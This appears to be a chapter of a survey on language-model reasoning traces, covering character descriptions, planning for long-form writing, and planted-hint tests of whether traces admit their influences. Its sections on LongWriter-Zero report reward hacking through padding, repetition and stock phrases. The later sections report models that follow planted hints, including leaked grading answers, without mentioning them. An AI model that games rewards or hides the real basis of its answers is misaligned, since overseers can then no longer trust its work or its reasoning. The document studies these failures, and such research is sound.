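Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that the built-in traces introduce verbosity or unsupported details. The lower grounding scores are consistent with unsupported details. Verbosity is a less convincing explanation, because the built-in traces were shorter than the supplied ones, and the descriptions that followed them were no longer than those written without reasoning (109 tokens against 111). Those descriptions had a more varied vocabulary (78% distinct words against 71%), but that could come from invented details or from paraphrase. The researchers did not publish any built-in traces or count the errors in them, so it is unclear whether the unsupported statements originated in the traces.

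Another possible reason is the model's training. When Yang and colleagues chose the first reasoning examples for their larger models, they removed requests for general text generation because the results are hard to verify. The examples for direct answers included creative writing, question answering and role-play. Later training covered a wider range of tasks in both modes, but the direct mode may still have been better prepared to write a paragraph about a character. The two modes in the experiment therefore differ in their training as well as in whether there is text between the tags.

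The model may also have reasoned too little. According to *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters cut its reasoning on mathematics problems from 8,003 tokens to 3,762 when the prompt contained a long input. A trace of 270 tokens about a whole novel could be a more extreme case of this shortening. If so, the result is weak evidence of how careful, extended reasoning would affect performance on the task.

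### Whether larger models have the same problem

Qwen3-8B is small, and by late 2026 it was far behind the best models. Small models seem especially prone to this kind of error. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that, on questions about a supplied text, small reasoning models made more severe grounding errors than larger ones, and that the errors were more pronounced in the traces than in the answers.

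Still, at least one model besides Qwen3-8B has the same problem. Papoudakis and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Google's Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model without reasoning training. When they prompted it to reason first, its PRISMA score fell from 13.65 to 11.90 with character mentions and from 11.76 to 11.16 with direct reading.

Larger Qwen3 models also lost accuracy when they reasoned about long inputs. On RULER, which tests retrieval from long texts, reasoning lowered the average score from 89.1 to 84.4 for the 8B model and from 95.0 to 92.2 for the largest, which has 235 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues, who ran the tests, suspect that the trace interferes with retrieval. Reasoning did raise the 8B model's score on a creative-writing benchmark, from 64.5 to 75.0.

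The effect of extended thinking can depend on the type of question. *HalluWorld* (2026) found that it reduced errors on questions that careful reading could answer, from 2.8% to 1.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. On questions about what events would lead to, it increased errors from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. The proposed explanation is that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states. Describing a character requires both careful reading and inference, so these results do not show whether thinking would help or hurt overall.

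Research on summaries is similarly mixed. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, found that the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5 wrote better-grounded summaries than GPT-4.1, especially of long documents. But these models differ from GPT-4.1 in many ways besides reasoning. When Yuan and Zhang varied only GPT-5's reasoning effort, more effort made its summaries less grounded on all three datasets they tried, none of which was fiction. When Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized scientific papers, the largest reasoning budget got the best score on one measure of grounding and the worst on another.

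*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that, when answering from memory, DeepSeek-R1 made more factual errors in long answers than DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model.

Larger models can therefore lose accuracy by reasoning, though how much they lose depends on the task and the amount of reasoning. Papoudakis and colleagues did not test a larger reasoning model on whole books, so their results don't show that current frontier models describe characters better with reasoning turned off.

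### A reward for the content of a trace

In chapter planning, the reward depended only on the plan, and the text before it went unchecked. Papoudakis and colleagues instead trained the separate model directly on what its trace contained. They first had a language model turn each reference description into a set of question-answer pairs, P. During training, the separate model wrote eight traces for each prompt, and a judge, again Qwen3-8B, compared the pairs in each trace T with those in P:

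$$\mathrm{precision}=\frac{\text{pairs in }T\text{ that }P\text{ supports}}{\text{all pairs in }T}\qquad \mathrm{recall}=\frac{\text{pairs in }P\text{ that }T\text{ supports}}{\text{all pairs in }P}$$

The reward is their harmonic mean, known as F1:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\mathrm{precision}\times\mathrm{recall}}{\mathrm{precision}+\mathrm{recall}}$$

Precision discourages the model from filling the trace with unsupported pairs, and recall discourages it from writing only one or two safe ones.

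Suppose the reference for Marta, the housekeeper who stole a letter, yields four pairs: she is the housekeeper, she steals the letter, she confesses to her sister, and she is resentful. The model writes a trace with five pairs:

| Question and answer in the trace | Supported by the reference | True in the novel |
|---|---|---|
| What is Marta's job? Housekeeper | Yes | Yes |
| What does Marta steal? A letter | Yes | Yes |
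| What does Marta burn? An envelope | No | Yes |
| What does Marta receive? A key | No | Yes |
| Whom does Marta lie to? The police | No | No |

Precision is 2/5, or 0.40. The trace covers two of the four reference pairs, so recall is 2/4, or 0.50. The reward is 2 × 0.40 × 0.50 / 0.90, or about 0.44.

If the model drops the invented lie to the police, precision rises to 2/4 and the reward to 0.50. The reward also rises to 0.50 if the model keeps the lie and drops the key, because the judge is given only the reference pairs and so treats a true detail that the study guide left out as an invention. This reward favours grounded content to the extent that the references are grounded, but the model also learns from it which facts study guides tend to mention.

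The judge also does not check the explanations, the part of a trace that looks most like reasoning, because the reward's formulas for precision and recall use only the questions and answers. GRPO still reinforces the explanations along with everything else in a successful trace.

The reward also does not check whether the model found a fact in the text it was reading. Training prompts could hold at most 17,684 tokens, or about one chunk, while the reference covers the whole book. A trace that names Marta as the thief after chapter 3 would earn credit even if the model guessed or remembered it. The model may well remember well-known books. Given only the title and the character's name, Qwen3-8B scored 11.97 on PRISMA for BookWorm, more than half its best result there, compared with 7.69 for the recent novels in CroSS.

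### What the supplied traces added

The trained traces significantly improved PRISMA scores in three of the seven comparisons and significantly lowered them in three. The gains were clearest with direct reading, on both datasets, probably because the separate model works through the book one chunk at a time. Its notes bring together facts that the generator, the model writing the description, might miss in 128,000 tokens. Hierarchical processing already goes through the book in chunks, and the trained trace lowered scores there. The best BookWorm score for Qwen3-8B, 19.99, came from hierarchical processing with an empty trace.

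Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that incremental processing does worse because each update has to reconcile new pairs with an unfinished description. GPT-4.1 mini, a stronger model but not a reasoning one, read the full text and did better, scoring 22.05 on BookWorm and 28.49 on CroSS.

Reinforcement learning added little to what prompting alone achieved. With direct reading, the untrained and trained traces led to almost identical PRISMA scores. In five of the seven comparisons, the percentage of described facts that the book supported was lower with the trained traces than with the untrained ones, though sometimes only slightly.

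The traces also changed only slightly. On BookWorm's validation set, with character mentions, the average trace grew from 8.6 question-answer pairs to 11.1, and its F1 rose from 16.27 to 16.96 on a scale of 100. Even after training, the reference description supported only about 15% of the pairs. Many of the others may be true, since an 89-word description leaves out most of the book, but some of the published pairs are poor. In one, the question is what event leads to Demon's time with the Peggots, the family next door, and the answer, "Time with Peggots", only repeats the question.

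The researchers also tried traces that began by choosing topics or picking out evidence sentences. Both produced more pairs but a lower F1. Yuan and Zhang tested a similar method, in which GPT-4.1 wrote and answered questions about a document before summarising it. The summaries were no better grounded than those from a plain prompt, although most of the documents were much shorter than a book.

### Whether the generator used the trace

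A supplied trace can't be an account of how the generator reached its description, because another model wrote the trace beforehand. But the comparison between conditions shows that it does affect the description. The strongest evidence comes from a test in which Papoudakis and colleagues used the reference pairs as the trace. The PRISMA score rose from 15.20 without a trace to 44.81 with this one. The generator and its method of selecting text from the book stayed the same, so the trace must have caused the rise. The generator can therefore make extensive use of a trace's content when that content is good.

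Ordinary traces had much less effect in the same setting. With an untrained trace, the score was 14.45, slightly lower than with no trace. When the researchers removed the answers, explanations and labels and left only the questions, the score was 14.02. They conclude that answers are essential, but a difference of 0.43 points is weak support for that. The questions also contain some information. For example, asking what leads to Demon's conflict with Stoner reveals that the two have a conflict.

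In one published example, the trace for Demon Copperhead includes an explanation that mentions the Peggots, "who become a significant part of his life". The same words appear in the description that followed, but not in the one written without a trace. The generator almost certainly copied them from the explanation, which the reward had not checked.

The Montraville example is harder to interpret. The trace refers to his discovery of Charlotte's relationship with his friend Belcour, and the description repeats this in nearly the same words, but according to the reference, Belcour deceived him. The error may have passed from the trace into the description. However, the description written without a trace also mentions "Charlotte's betrayal", so the generator may have misread the novel on its own and taken only the phrasing from the trace.

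To test whether the generator uses a particular item in the trace, researchers could keep the book and the rest of the trace fixed and change that item's answer to a plausible alternative, such as "Mr. Harlow" instead of "Mr. Crickson", with the explanation changed to match. If the generator then named Mr. Harlow as the foster father, it must have taken the name from the trace. If it still named Mr. Crickson, the name came from the book, the model's memory or another item. Deleting the item would reveal less, because the generator could still find the name in the book.

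The generator's output varies from run to run, so experimenters would need several descriptions for each version and would have to repeat the test over many items and characters. Even then, a changed answer makes the trace contradict the book, and a generator that follows the book when the two conflict might still rely on the trace when they agree.

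## Planning before writing very long texts

A model that writes a whole story has no existing book to check its plan against and no reference description to match. In *LongWriter-Zero* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Wu, Bai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model that plans and then writes texts of thousands of words. Like R1-Zero, the model started as a base model (Qwen2.5-32B) and learned through GRPO, without example responses to imitate. Three other scores replaced R1-Zero's accuracy reward.

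### Three reward models

The first score is for length. Another language model, QwQ-32B, reads each request and estimates a suitable range of word counts, from L_low to L_high. A text of n words then scores

$$r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1 & L_{\text{low}}\le n\le L_{\text{high}}\\[2pt] n/L_{\text{low}} & n<L_{\text{low}}\\[2pt] (L_{\text{max}}-n)/(L_{\text{max}}-L_{\text{high}}) & n>L_{\text{high}}\end{cases}$$

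For a 3,000-word essay, the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words. A draft of 1,350 words scores 0.5, and above 3,300 words the score falls linearly to zero at the maximum length, L_max.

The second score comes from a learned reward model, a network that imitates human preferences. People labelled which of two responses to a request was better, and a copy of Qwen2.5-72B learned to give the better response, w, a higher score than the worse one, l. Training assumes that the chance of a person preferring w depends on the difference between the scores:

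$$P(w\text{ preferred to }l)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}$$

A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 to 88%.

The third score is for format. The output must contain exactly one block of thinking followed by one answer, and it loses credit for repetition. Without that penalty, the model could reach the target length by writing nearly the same paragraph again and again.

Wu and colleagues calculate a separate advantage for each score within the group of outputs, then take the average:

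$$A_{\text{final}}=\tfrac{1}{3}\,(A_{\text{length}}+A_{\text{write}}+A_{\text{format}})$$

Suppose four outputs have the same format score, so format contributes nothing:

| Output | Length score | Writing score | Length advantage | Writing advantage | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 6 | +1 | +1 | +0.67 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.67 |
| D | 0.5 | 6 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

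With raw scores, the four-point gap in writing would outweigh the half-point gap in length. Here the two gaps count equally, so A and D tie. The drawback, as with the rewards for chapter plans, is that a trivial difference in length can count as much as a large one.

None of the three scores measures whether the plan is sound or whether the text follows it.

### Training with and without a thinking stage

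In the training prompt, Wu and colleagues told the model to think before writing, with steps such as brainstorming, outlining, choosing a style, considering the audience and checking quality. They also told it to review and refine the work. For comparison, they trained a second copy with a prompt to write the finished text directly.

The thinking version received almost no writing reward at first because it had to learn the layout, but it later overtook the version without thinking. Its plans grew longer, then levelled off in length. Wu and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point, more planning takes up room that the text needs.

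The final model began as Qwen2.5-32B and first received extra pretraining on 30 billion tokens of books, reports and papers. About 1% of this material was traces from the earlier thinking version, so the final model had examples of planning to learn from.

| Model | WritingBench, all | WritingBench, literature and art | Arena-Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 8.04 | 7.6 | 668 |
| With thinking | 8.12 | 7.8 | 1221 |
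| With thinking and extra pretraining | 8.69 | 8.4 | 1447 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.55 | 8.6 | 1343 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.68 | 8.7 | 1343 |

WritingBench uses a small critic model to score responses to 1,200 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. Arena-Write uses a judge to compare responses to 100 prompts with those of six other models, and computes an Elo rating from the results. The final model had the highest overall score on both benchmarks, but not the highest score in literature and art.

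The gap between thinking and answering directly is large on Arena-Write but small on WritingBench. On Arena-Write it is 553 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 96% of head-to-head comparisons, while on WritingBench it is only 0.08. Wu and colleagues note that a single critic can give strong models similar scores. But the Arena-Write judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the model from which they built the writing reward, so the judge and the reward may favor the same kinds of writing. The thinking prompt also asked for detailed, well-structured work of the highest quality, and the direct prompt did not, so some of the gap may come from that instruction rather than from the plan.

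GPT-4.1 and three human annotators also preferred the final model to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. This supports the model as a whole, but those judges did not compare versions with and without thinking.

Other models gain little from thinking when they write. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three pairs of thinking and non-thinking models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Thinking raised WritingBench scores by only 0.3 to 1.2% but doubled or tripled scores on the 2025 AIME. The traces for writing tasks consisted mostly of planning, with very little of the verification and backtracking that helped in mathematics.

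### The plan for a ghost story

Wu and colleagues published three traces from the final model. One responds to a request for a very scary 400-word ghost story in the first person with clear logic. The trace is longer than the story. It sets the story in an abandoned childhood home and lists possible events: the narrator returns after ten years to fetch an heirloom, hears a child laughing, and finds a rocking chair and the ghost of the mother, who died giving birth to the narrator. The trace then covers structure, style, audience and pitfalls, most of which the training prompt had listed.

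Nearly all of these events appear in the story, as one would expect if the model followed its plan. But some of the overlap may just reflect the genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not have this plan, also wrote about a haunted rocking chair when given the same request.

Near the end, the trace includes the reminder "Check for any logical inconsistencies", but no check follows. The story opens with the narrator remembering the mother "rocking me to sleep while she hummed lullabies", but the next paragraph reveals that she died in childbirth. The FlawedFictions benchmark uses stories with planted continuity errors of this kind. A mention of checking in a trace is therefore poor evidence that the model checked anything.

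More recent models also plan selectively. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) examined traces from Qwen3.5-27B and summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning. The models reasoned mainly about consistency and the required format, even when the prompt told them to follow changes in the reader's experience, such as suspense.

### How models exploit scores for writing

Wu and colleagues describe three ways LongWriter-Zero exploited its rewards during training. It used stock openings such as "Early morning...", which reliably scored well, padded texts with slightly reworded copies of earlier passages, and inserted sophisticated-sounding words that raised the writing score, whether or not they were needed. Stronger checks on structure and repetition reduced these problems but did not eliminate them. The researchers had also set GRPO's drift penalty, which can limit such exploitation, to zero.

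An outside test found much more serious repetition. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) gave LongWriter-Zero 180 story prompts that called for 1,000 to 12,000 words. In a typical output, 58% of non-empty lines repeated an earlier line word for word. The model also wrote about 10,000 words whatever length the prompt asked for. When the target was 2,000 to 3,000, the median story had 10,990. The model scored −27.1 on a quality scale where human stories averaged 68.7.

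Rajendhran and colleagues were testing their own model against this one, and they acknowledge that their prompts were unlike those used to train it. It repeated itself far less on two other benchmarks, where its outputs averaged about 3,000 words. Still, the length and format rewards were supposed to prevent both faults, and the repetition was worst in very long texts, which are the model's main purpose.

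One way to detect reward exploitation is to check whether the reward score keeps rising while a separate benchmark score falls. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses this test for creative writing. LongWriter-Zero would have passed it on Arena-Write, where its rating rose throughout training, but the test works only if the benchmark can detect faults that the reward misses.

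Similar problems occur in other systems. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), answers to open-ended requests kept getting longer until the researchers added length penalties. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) shows a story in which a model inserted a string of meaningless symbols in the middle of the first sentence. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), Huang, He and colleagues tested more than 20 reward models and concluded that they still could not judge long texts well.

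Rajendhran and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with a large language model judge that scores six strengths and ten kinds of fault, quoting the story as evidence. This reward needed corrections too. Models that optimised for the strengths produced purple prose, so the researchers added a penalty for overwrought language. Shorter stories gave the judge fewer sentences to find fault with, so they also scaled the reward by length.

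Another option is to compare texts directly. In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a text a reward of 1 if a judge preferred it to a reference text, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Whenever the model won, they replaced the reference with a stronger one. In a simpler version with a fixed set of references, comparison raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WritingBench score from 83.71 to 86.98, while scoring each text on its own raised it only to 84.50.

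Lei and colleagues also found that training on long outputs helped with long inputs. Their training prompts averaged under 1,000 tokens, but the models improved on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning about much longer documents. The Qwen model's score rose from 29.6 to 31.8 and a Llama model's from 30.2 to 32.8. Training both models to imitate good texts had lowered their scores. Lei and colleagues suggest that writing a coherent long text requires a model to keep track of what it has already written. The overall gains are small, and on the longest documents Qwen improved from 21.3 to 26.5 but Llama fell from 26.9 to 24.1, so it is hard to say whether such training would help a model read novels.

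### Working backwards from a finished text

Wang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, avoided reward models altogether. They started with a request x and a good finished text y, and searched for a trace z that made the text as predictable as possible:

$$z^{*}=\arg\min_{z}\ \mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x,z)$$

Gurung and Lapata used a similar measure as a reward for chapter plans. Here the measure selects training examples, which the model then learns to imitate.

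Suppose the finished story ends with a lighthouse keeper who puts out his lamp to save a flock of birds. The search would go like this:

1. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, receives the request and the finished story. It writes a trace as if it had not yet started the story. One passage reads "I need a strong ending."
2. The model rewrites one passage at a time, with the request, the story and the rest of the trace in view. One candidate is "Hmm, maybe the ending should surprise people." Another is "Hmm, maybe the keeper puts out the lamp himself, to save the birds."
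3. The software puts each candidate into the trace and measures the story's perplexity. Perhaps it is 9.0 with the original passage, 8.9 with the first candidate and 8.1 with the second.
4. It keeps the passage with the lowest perplexity. The original is always among the options, so a step can never make the result worse.
5. It moves on to another passage and stops after ten steps, or earlier if the measure reaches a threshold.

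Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.25. Perplexity as usually defined cannot fall below 1, so 0.25 is probably the average loss per token, which would correspond to a perplexity of about 1.28.

Under the instructions, the model must not copy the text and should include phrases such as "wait" and "hmm". It also must not use the past tense, because the trace is supposed to come before the writing. In the example, the "maybe" expresses doubt about an ending the model has already seen. So the trace is not a record of how anyone wrote the story, even if it would make a good plan for writing it.

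After removing repetitive traces, Wang and colleagues had 20,000 examples. Artistic writing made up 48% of them, and 76.1% of that was creative and narrative writing, or about 7,300 examples (37% of the set). Adding material on subjects such as mathematics and coding brought the full training set to 37,000 examples and lowered the creative and narrative share to about 20%.

The share of stories in LongWriter-Zero's training data is less clear, because Wu and colleagues give no figure for stories among the reinforcement-learning prompts, which came from real conversations with chatbots. Chinese novels made up 40% of the extra pretraining material, and another 38% came from categories that mix fiction with other writing.

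### Whether the model uses such a plan

Wang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on their examples and called the result DeepWriter-8B. The table shows its scores and those of versions trained on altered data.

| Model | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, creative tasks | WritingBench, literature and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWriter-8B | 91.3 | 87.5 | 70.6 |
| First-draft traces, without the search | 83.2 | 84.4 | 65.6 |
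| No prompting for "hmm" and "wait" | 86.9 | 82.8 | 62.0 |
| None of the 20,000 examples | 82.9 | 73.7 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.2 | 85.3 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 87.6 | 77.9 |

Liu and colleagues found a smaller advantage in a separate evaluation on WritingBench. A model trained by this method scored 73.10, compared with 71.84 for plain Qwen3-8B and 76.56 for LongWriter-Zero.

DeepWriter probably uses its plans when it writes. Although the traces were written after the texts, they come first in the training examples, and the search selected them because they make the text easier to predict. Using the trace therefore improves the model's predictions, so training encourages it. When DeepWriter answers a new request, it has no finished text to work from, so it must write the plan first, and everything it writes afterwards can depend on that plan.

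The results without the search fit this explanation. Those traces also came from a model that had seen the finished text, but they were not selected for how predictable they made it. The model trained on them did worse than plain Qwen3-8B on all three measures, so the content of the traces mattered during training. The bottom row of altered data is less informative, because removing the examples removes the finished texts as well as the traces.

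Wang and colleagues did not train a model on the same texts without traces, but Liu and colleagues ran that comparison on their own data. They had one model draft a text and another criticise it. The first model then rewrote the criticism as its own second thoughts and revised the draft. A model trained on the complete traces and final texts scored 80.71 on WritingBench, and one trained on the final texts alone scored 76.70. Both models learned from the same final texts, so learning to write the traces helped. However, these traces were produced before the final texts, so the result may not fully apply to traces written after the text.

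Rajendhran and colleagues provide a more direct hint. They trained a model on groups of outputs that each included a human story, preceded by a trace that Gemini 3 Flash had written for it, and later tested whether the model could reproduce these stories. Given only the prompt, it never reproduced a passage of 50 tokens in 500 attempts. Given the original trace and the first 50 to 200 tokens of the story, it reproduced such a passage about 17% of the time, and in 6 to 7% of cases it reproduced the next 2,048 tokens exactly. The trace may have helped the model recall the story, but the researchers did not test the opening tokens without the trace.

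None of these experiments changes a detail of the plan, the way swapping Mr. Crickson for Mr. Harlow would change a character trace. A researcher could edit the lighthouse plan so that the keeper leaves the lamp burning, then check whether the birds die more often in the resulting stories than in those written from the original plan.

Liu and colleagues rewarded agreement between plan and text. A passage of self-criticism earned credit only if it identified a real problem and proposed a suitable fix, and the final text carried out that fix. This training raised the WritingBench score from 82.22 to 83.80 and shortened the traces by 20%. It also makes a trace a better guide to what the text will contain. But a plan and a text can agree because the model would have made the same choices without the plan.

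## Planted hints: do models say what influenced them?

Nobody knows everything that influenced a model's output, so nobody can check whether the trace mentions every influence. In planted-hint tests, researchers therefore add one influence themselves and look for it in the trace.

### How the test works

Researchers usually run the test on multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question with no hint. Suppose it chooses B.
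2. It answers the same question again, but the prompt now contains a hint that points to another option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. If the answer moves to D, the researchers keep the case. They discard it if the model stays with B or moves to A or C.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the trace from the second run and decides whether it verbalises the hint.

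The score is the share of the kept cases in which the trace verbalises the hint.

Some answers would have moved to D anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. In those cases there was no influence to report, so counting them as failures makes the score too low. Chen, Benton and colleagues corrected for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the best-known study of this kind. They assumed that chance moves spread evenly over the options. Let n be the number of options, p the share of questions on which the answer moves to the hinted option, and q the share on which it moves to any other option. Leaving out the original answer and the hinted one, there are n − 2 options, so chance should move the answer to any particular option on a share q/(n − 2) of the questions. The share α of moves that the hint explains, and the corrected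 score, are then

$$\alpha=1-\frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}\qquad\qquad F_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{F}{\alpha}$$

where F is the raw score.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. When the hint is added, the model switches to the hinted option on 200 questions and to one of the other two on 60. That is about 30 switches to each unhinted option, so chance should also account for about 30 of the switches to the hinted one. The hint explains the remaining 170 or so, which makes α 170 / 200, or 0.85. If the model verbalises the hint in 51 of the 200 traces, the raw score is 25.5% and the corrected score is 51 / 170, or 30%.

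A high score does not show that a model's traces are faithful in general, because the test covers only one influence. Researchers disagree about what a low score shows.

### The first results

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before reinforcement learning for reasoning was common. In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. The pattern affected the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention it. The post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as a test of a simple picture in which the question determines the trace and the trace determines the answer. If that picture were right, traces giving the same reasons would have led to the same answer with or without the pattern.

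Chen and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using six kinds of hint. According to a summary by Anthropic, where they did the work, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and R1 39%. The rates varied with the kind of hint. When the prompt offered an answer obtained through unauthorised access to a system, Claude mentioned this 41% of the time and R1 19%. A commentary, *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful*, adds that Claude never mentioned inferring an answer from code, and that it sometimes mentioned a visual pattern, which R1 almost never did.

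Traces that left out the hint often contained an invented argument for the wrong option and were substantially longer on average than traces that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Scores were also lower on harder questions. Chen and colleagues tried to raise the scores by further training, with limited success.

Anthropic acknowledges that the set-up was contrived and that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a reasoning trace. The second limitation became central to later work.

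### Twelve open models and three ways of scoring them

Later tests produced much higher figures. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Five of the six kinds of hint were added text, and these moved the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace verbalised the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and OLMo-3.1, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

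R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the newer hints were easier to notice and mention. For example, one prompt stated in plain English which answer the grading system expected, whereas the original test used a snippet of code. The model behind the online service may also have changed, and the judge may have been more lenient.

A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), shows how much the score depends on the scoring method. It applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces. Searching for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave an overall score of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the traces without such phrases raised it to 82.6%. The third method, in which Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the model had relied on the hint, gave 69.7%. The table compares the last two methods.

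| Hint | What the prompt contained | Phrases and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model had chosen this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | The opinion of a Stanford professor | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags with an answer key | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | The answer that the grading software expected | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | An answer taken from a private database | 88.4% | 79.4% |

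For the professor hint, 883 traces passed under the first method and failed under the second, while only 2 did the reverse. Nearly all of these traces mentioned the professor, but the two methods differed in whether they counted the opinion as a reason or only as a passing mention. The choice of method also changed the models' ranking. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the first method, with 98.9%, and seventh under the second, with 68.3%, while OLMo-3.1 moved from ninth to third. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, because they depend on how the traces were judged as well as on the model.

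Young also compared the traces with the answers that followed them. A third paper, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used a keyword search on 10,506 cases in which models had followed a wrong hint:

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the extreme case, with hint-related words in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. The search probably exaggerates the difference, because its keywords included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in any long piece of reasoning. An answer may also omit the hint because it only briefly justifies the chosen option. Even so, someone who reads only the answers will miss most of the acknowledgements.

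### Correct hints and wrong hints

In 2026, a researcher repeated Chen and colleagues' test on 30 models, using an automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Anthropic had stated in documents published with its newer models that those models used such hints too rarely for the test to be informative. In the replication, every Claude model followed hints, including wrong ones, though the newer models did so less often than the models in the original study.

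All 30 models verbalised wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. A likely reason is that a model can find a sound argument for a correct answer and then doesn't need to cite the hint. The judge required a trace both to mention the hint and to depend on it, and dependence is hard to establish when the trace also contains a good argument. When the researcher counted any mention, the median difference fell to 21 points.

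The usual correction for chance misses one of its effects on correct hints. A correct hint can change an answer only on a question that the model first got wrong, and a model often gets such a question right on a second attempt, so chance changes favour the hinted option instead of spreading evenly. The researcher asked these questions five times without a hint and discarded the roughly 41% that the model ever answered correctly. A median difference of 19 points remained. The samples were small (on one of the two question sets, all but one model had only 14 to 63 usable questions), but the difference had the same direction in all 30 cases.

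*Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) found an even larger contrast. On 445 logic puzzles, R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint 94.6% of the time and helpful hints less than 2% of the time. It also rechecked its answers less often when it had a helpful hint, so these hints affected its reasoning even though it rarely acknowledged them.

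In the story of the missing letter, the user correctly suspects Marta, so this suspicion is the kind of hint that models seem least likely to mention.

Redwood Research's system could not reproduce the original figures for R1. The model followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and the researcher could not explain why. R1's traces also verbalised the hint far more often than originally reported when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, though the verbalisation score came close to the original when the older Claude 3 Opus was used instead.

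The two judges disagreed about one of R1's traces, which concerns a mentally competent 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin. The hint, leaked grading code, pointed to asking a court to appoint a guardian. The trace repeatedly favours respecting the refusal, but R1 chose the guardian. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the trace verbalised the hint, and Claude 3 Opus judged that it did not.

The newest Claude models and all the closed GPT and Gemini models in the replication show users only a summary of their reasoning, not the trace itself. The GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them, but an outsider can't tell whether the hint was missing from the trace or only from the summary.

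### Contradictory answers without a hint

All these results depend on an artificial hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces without planting hints. They asked a model whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Unless the two are equal, one answer should be yes and the other no, even if the model is wrong about which is bigger.

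Some models systematically answered yes to both questions or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. For example, when asked whether one river is longer than another, a model might put the first at 320 kilometres and the second at 300. When asked whether the second is longer, it might put the first at 280. Each trace makes sense alone, so a reader can see the contradiction only by comparing them. Preliminary evidence suggests that the cause is a bias towards yes or no, which is not mentioned in the traces.

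This happened with about 13% of 4,834 pairs for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% (about 18 pairs) for R1 and 0.04% (about 2 pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These rates are not comparable with the hint results, because they are shares of all pairs, including those in which no bias was at work, whereas a hint test counts only cases in which the influence changed the answer. They show that this bias rarely decided the two reasoning models' answers, but not how often such models verbalise a bias when they have one.

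### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which challenges the use of chains of thought to interpret models, estimates that 244 papers in a sample of 1,000 recent ones using chains of thought treated them this way. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that much of the evidence against traces rests on mistaking incompleteness for unfaithfulness. A network's computation is spread over many components at once, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out, and a trace may omit the hint without being unfaithful.

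They first ran the usual test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of traces did not mention the hint. They then applied two other tests to these traces. One replaces the trace with dots, and the other makes the model unlearn individual steps. For some models, more than half of the traces they could test by unlearning counted as faithful.

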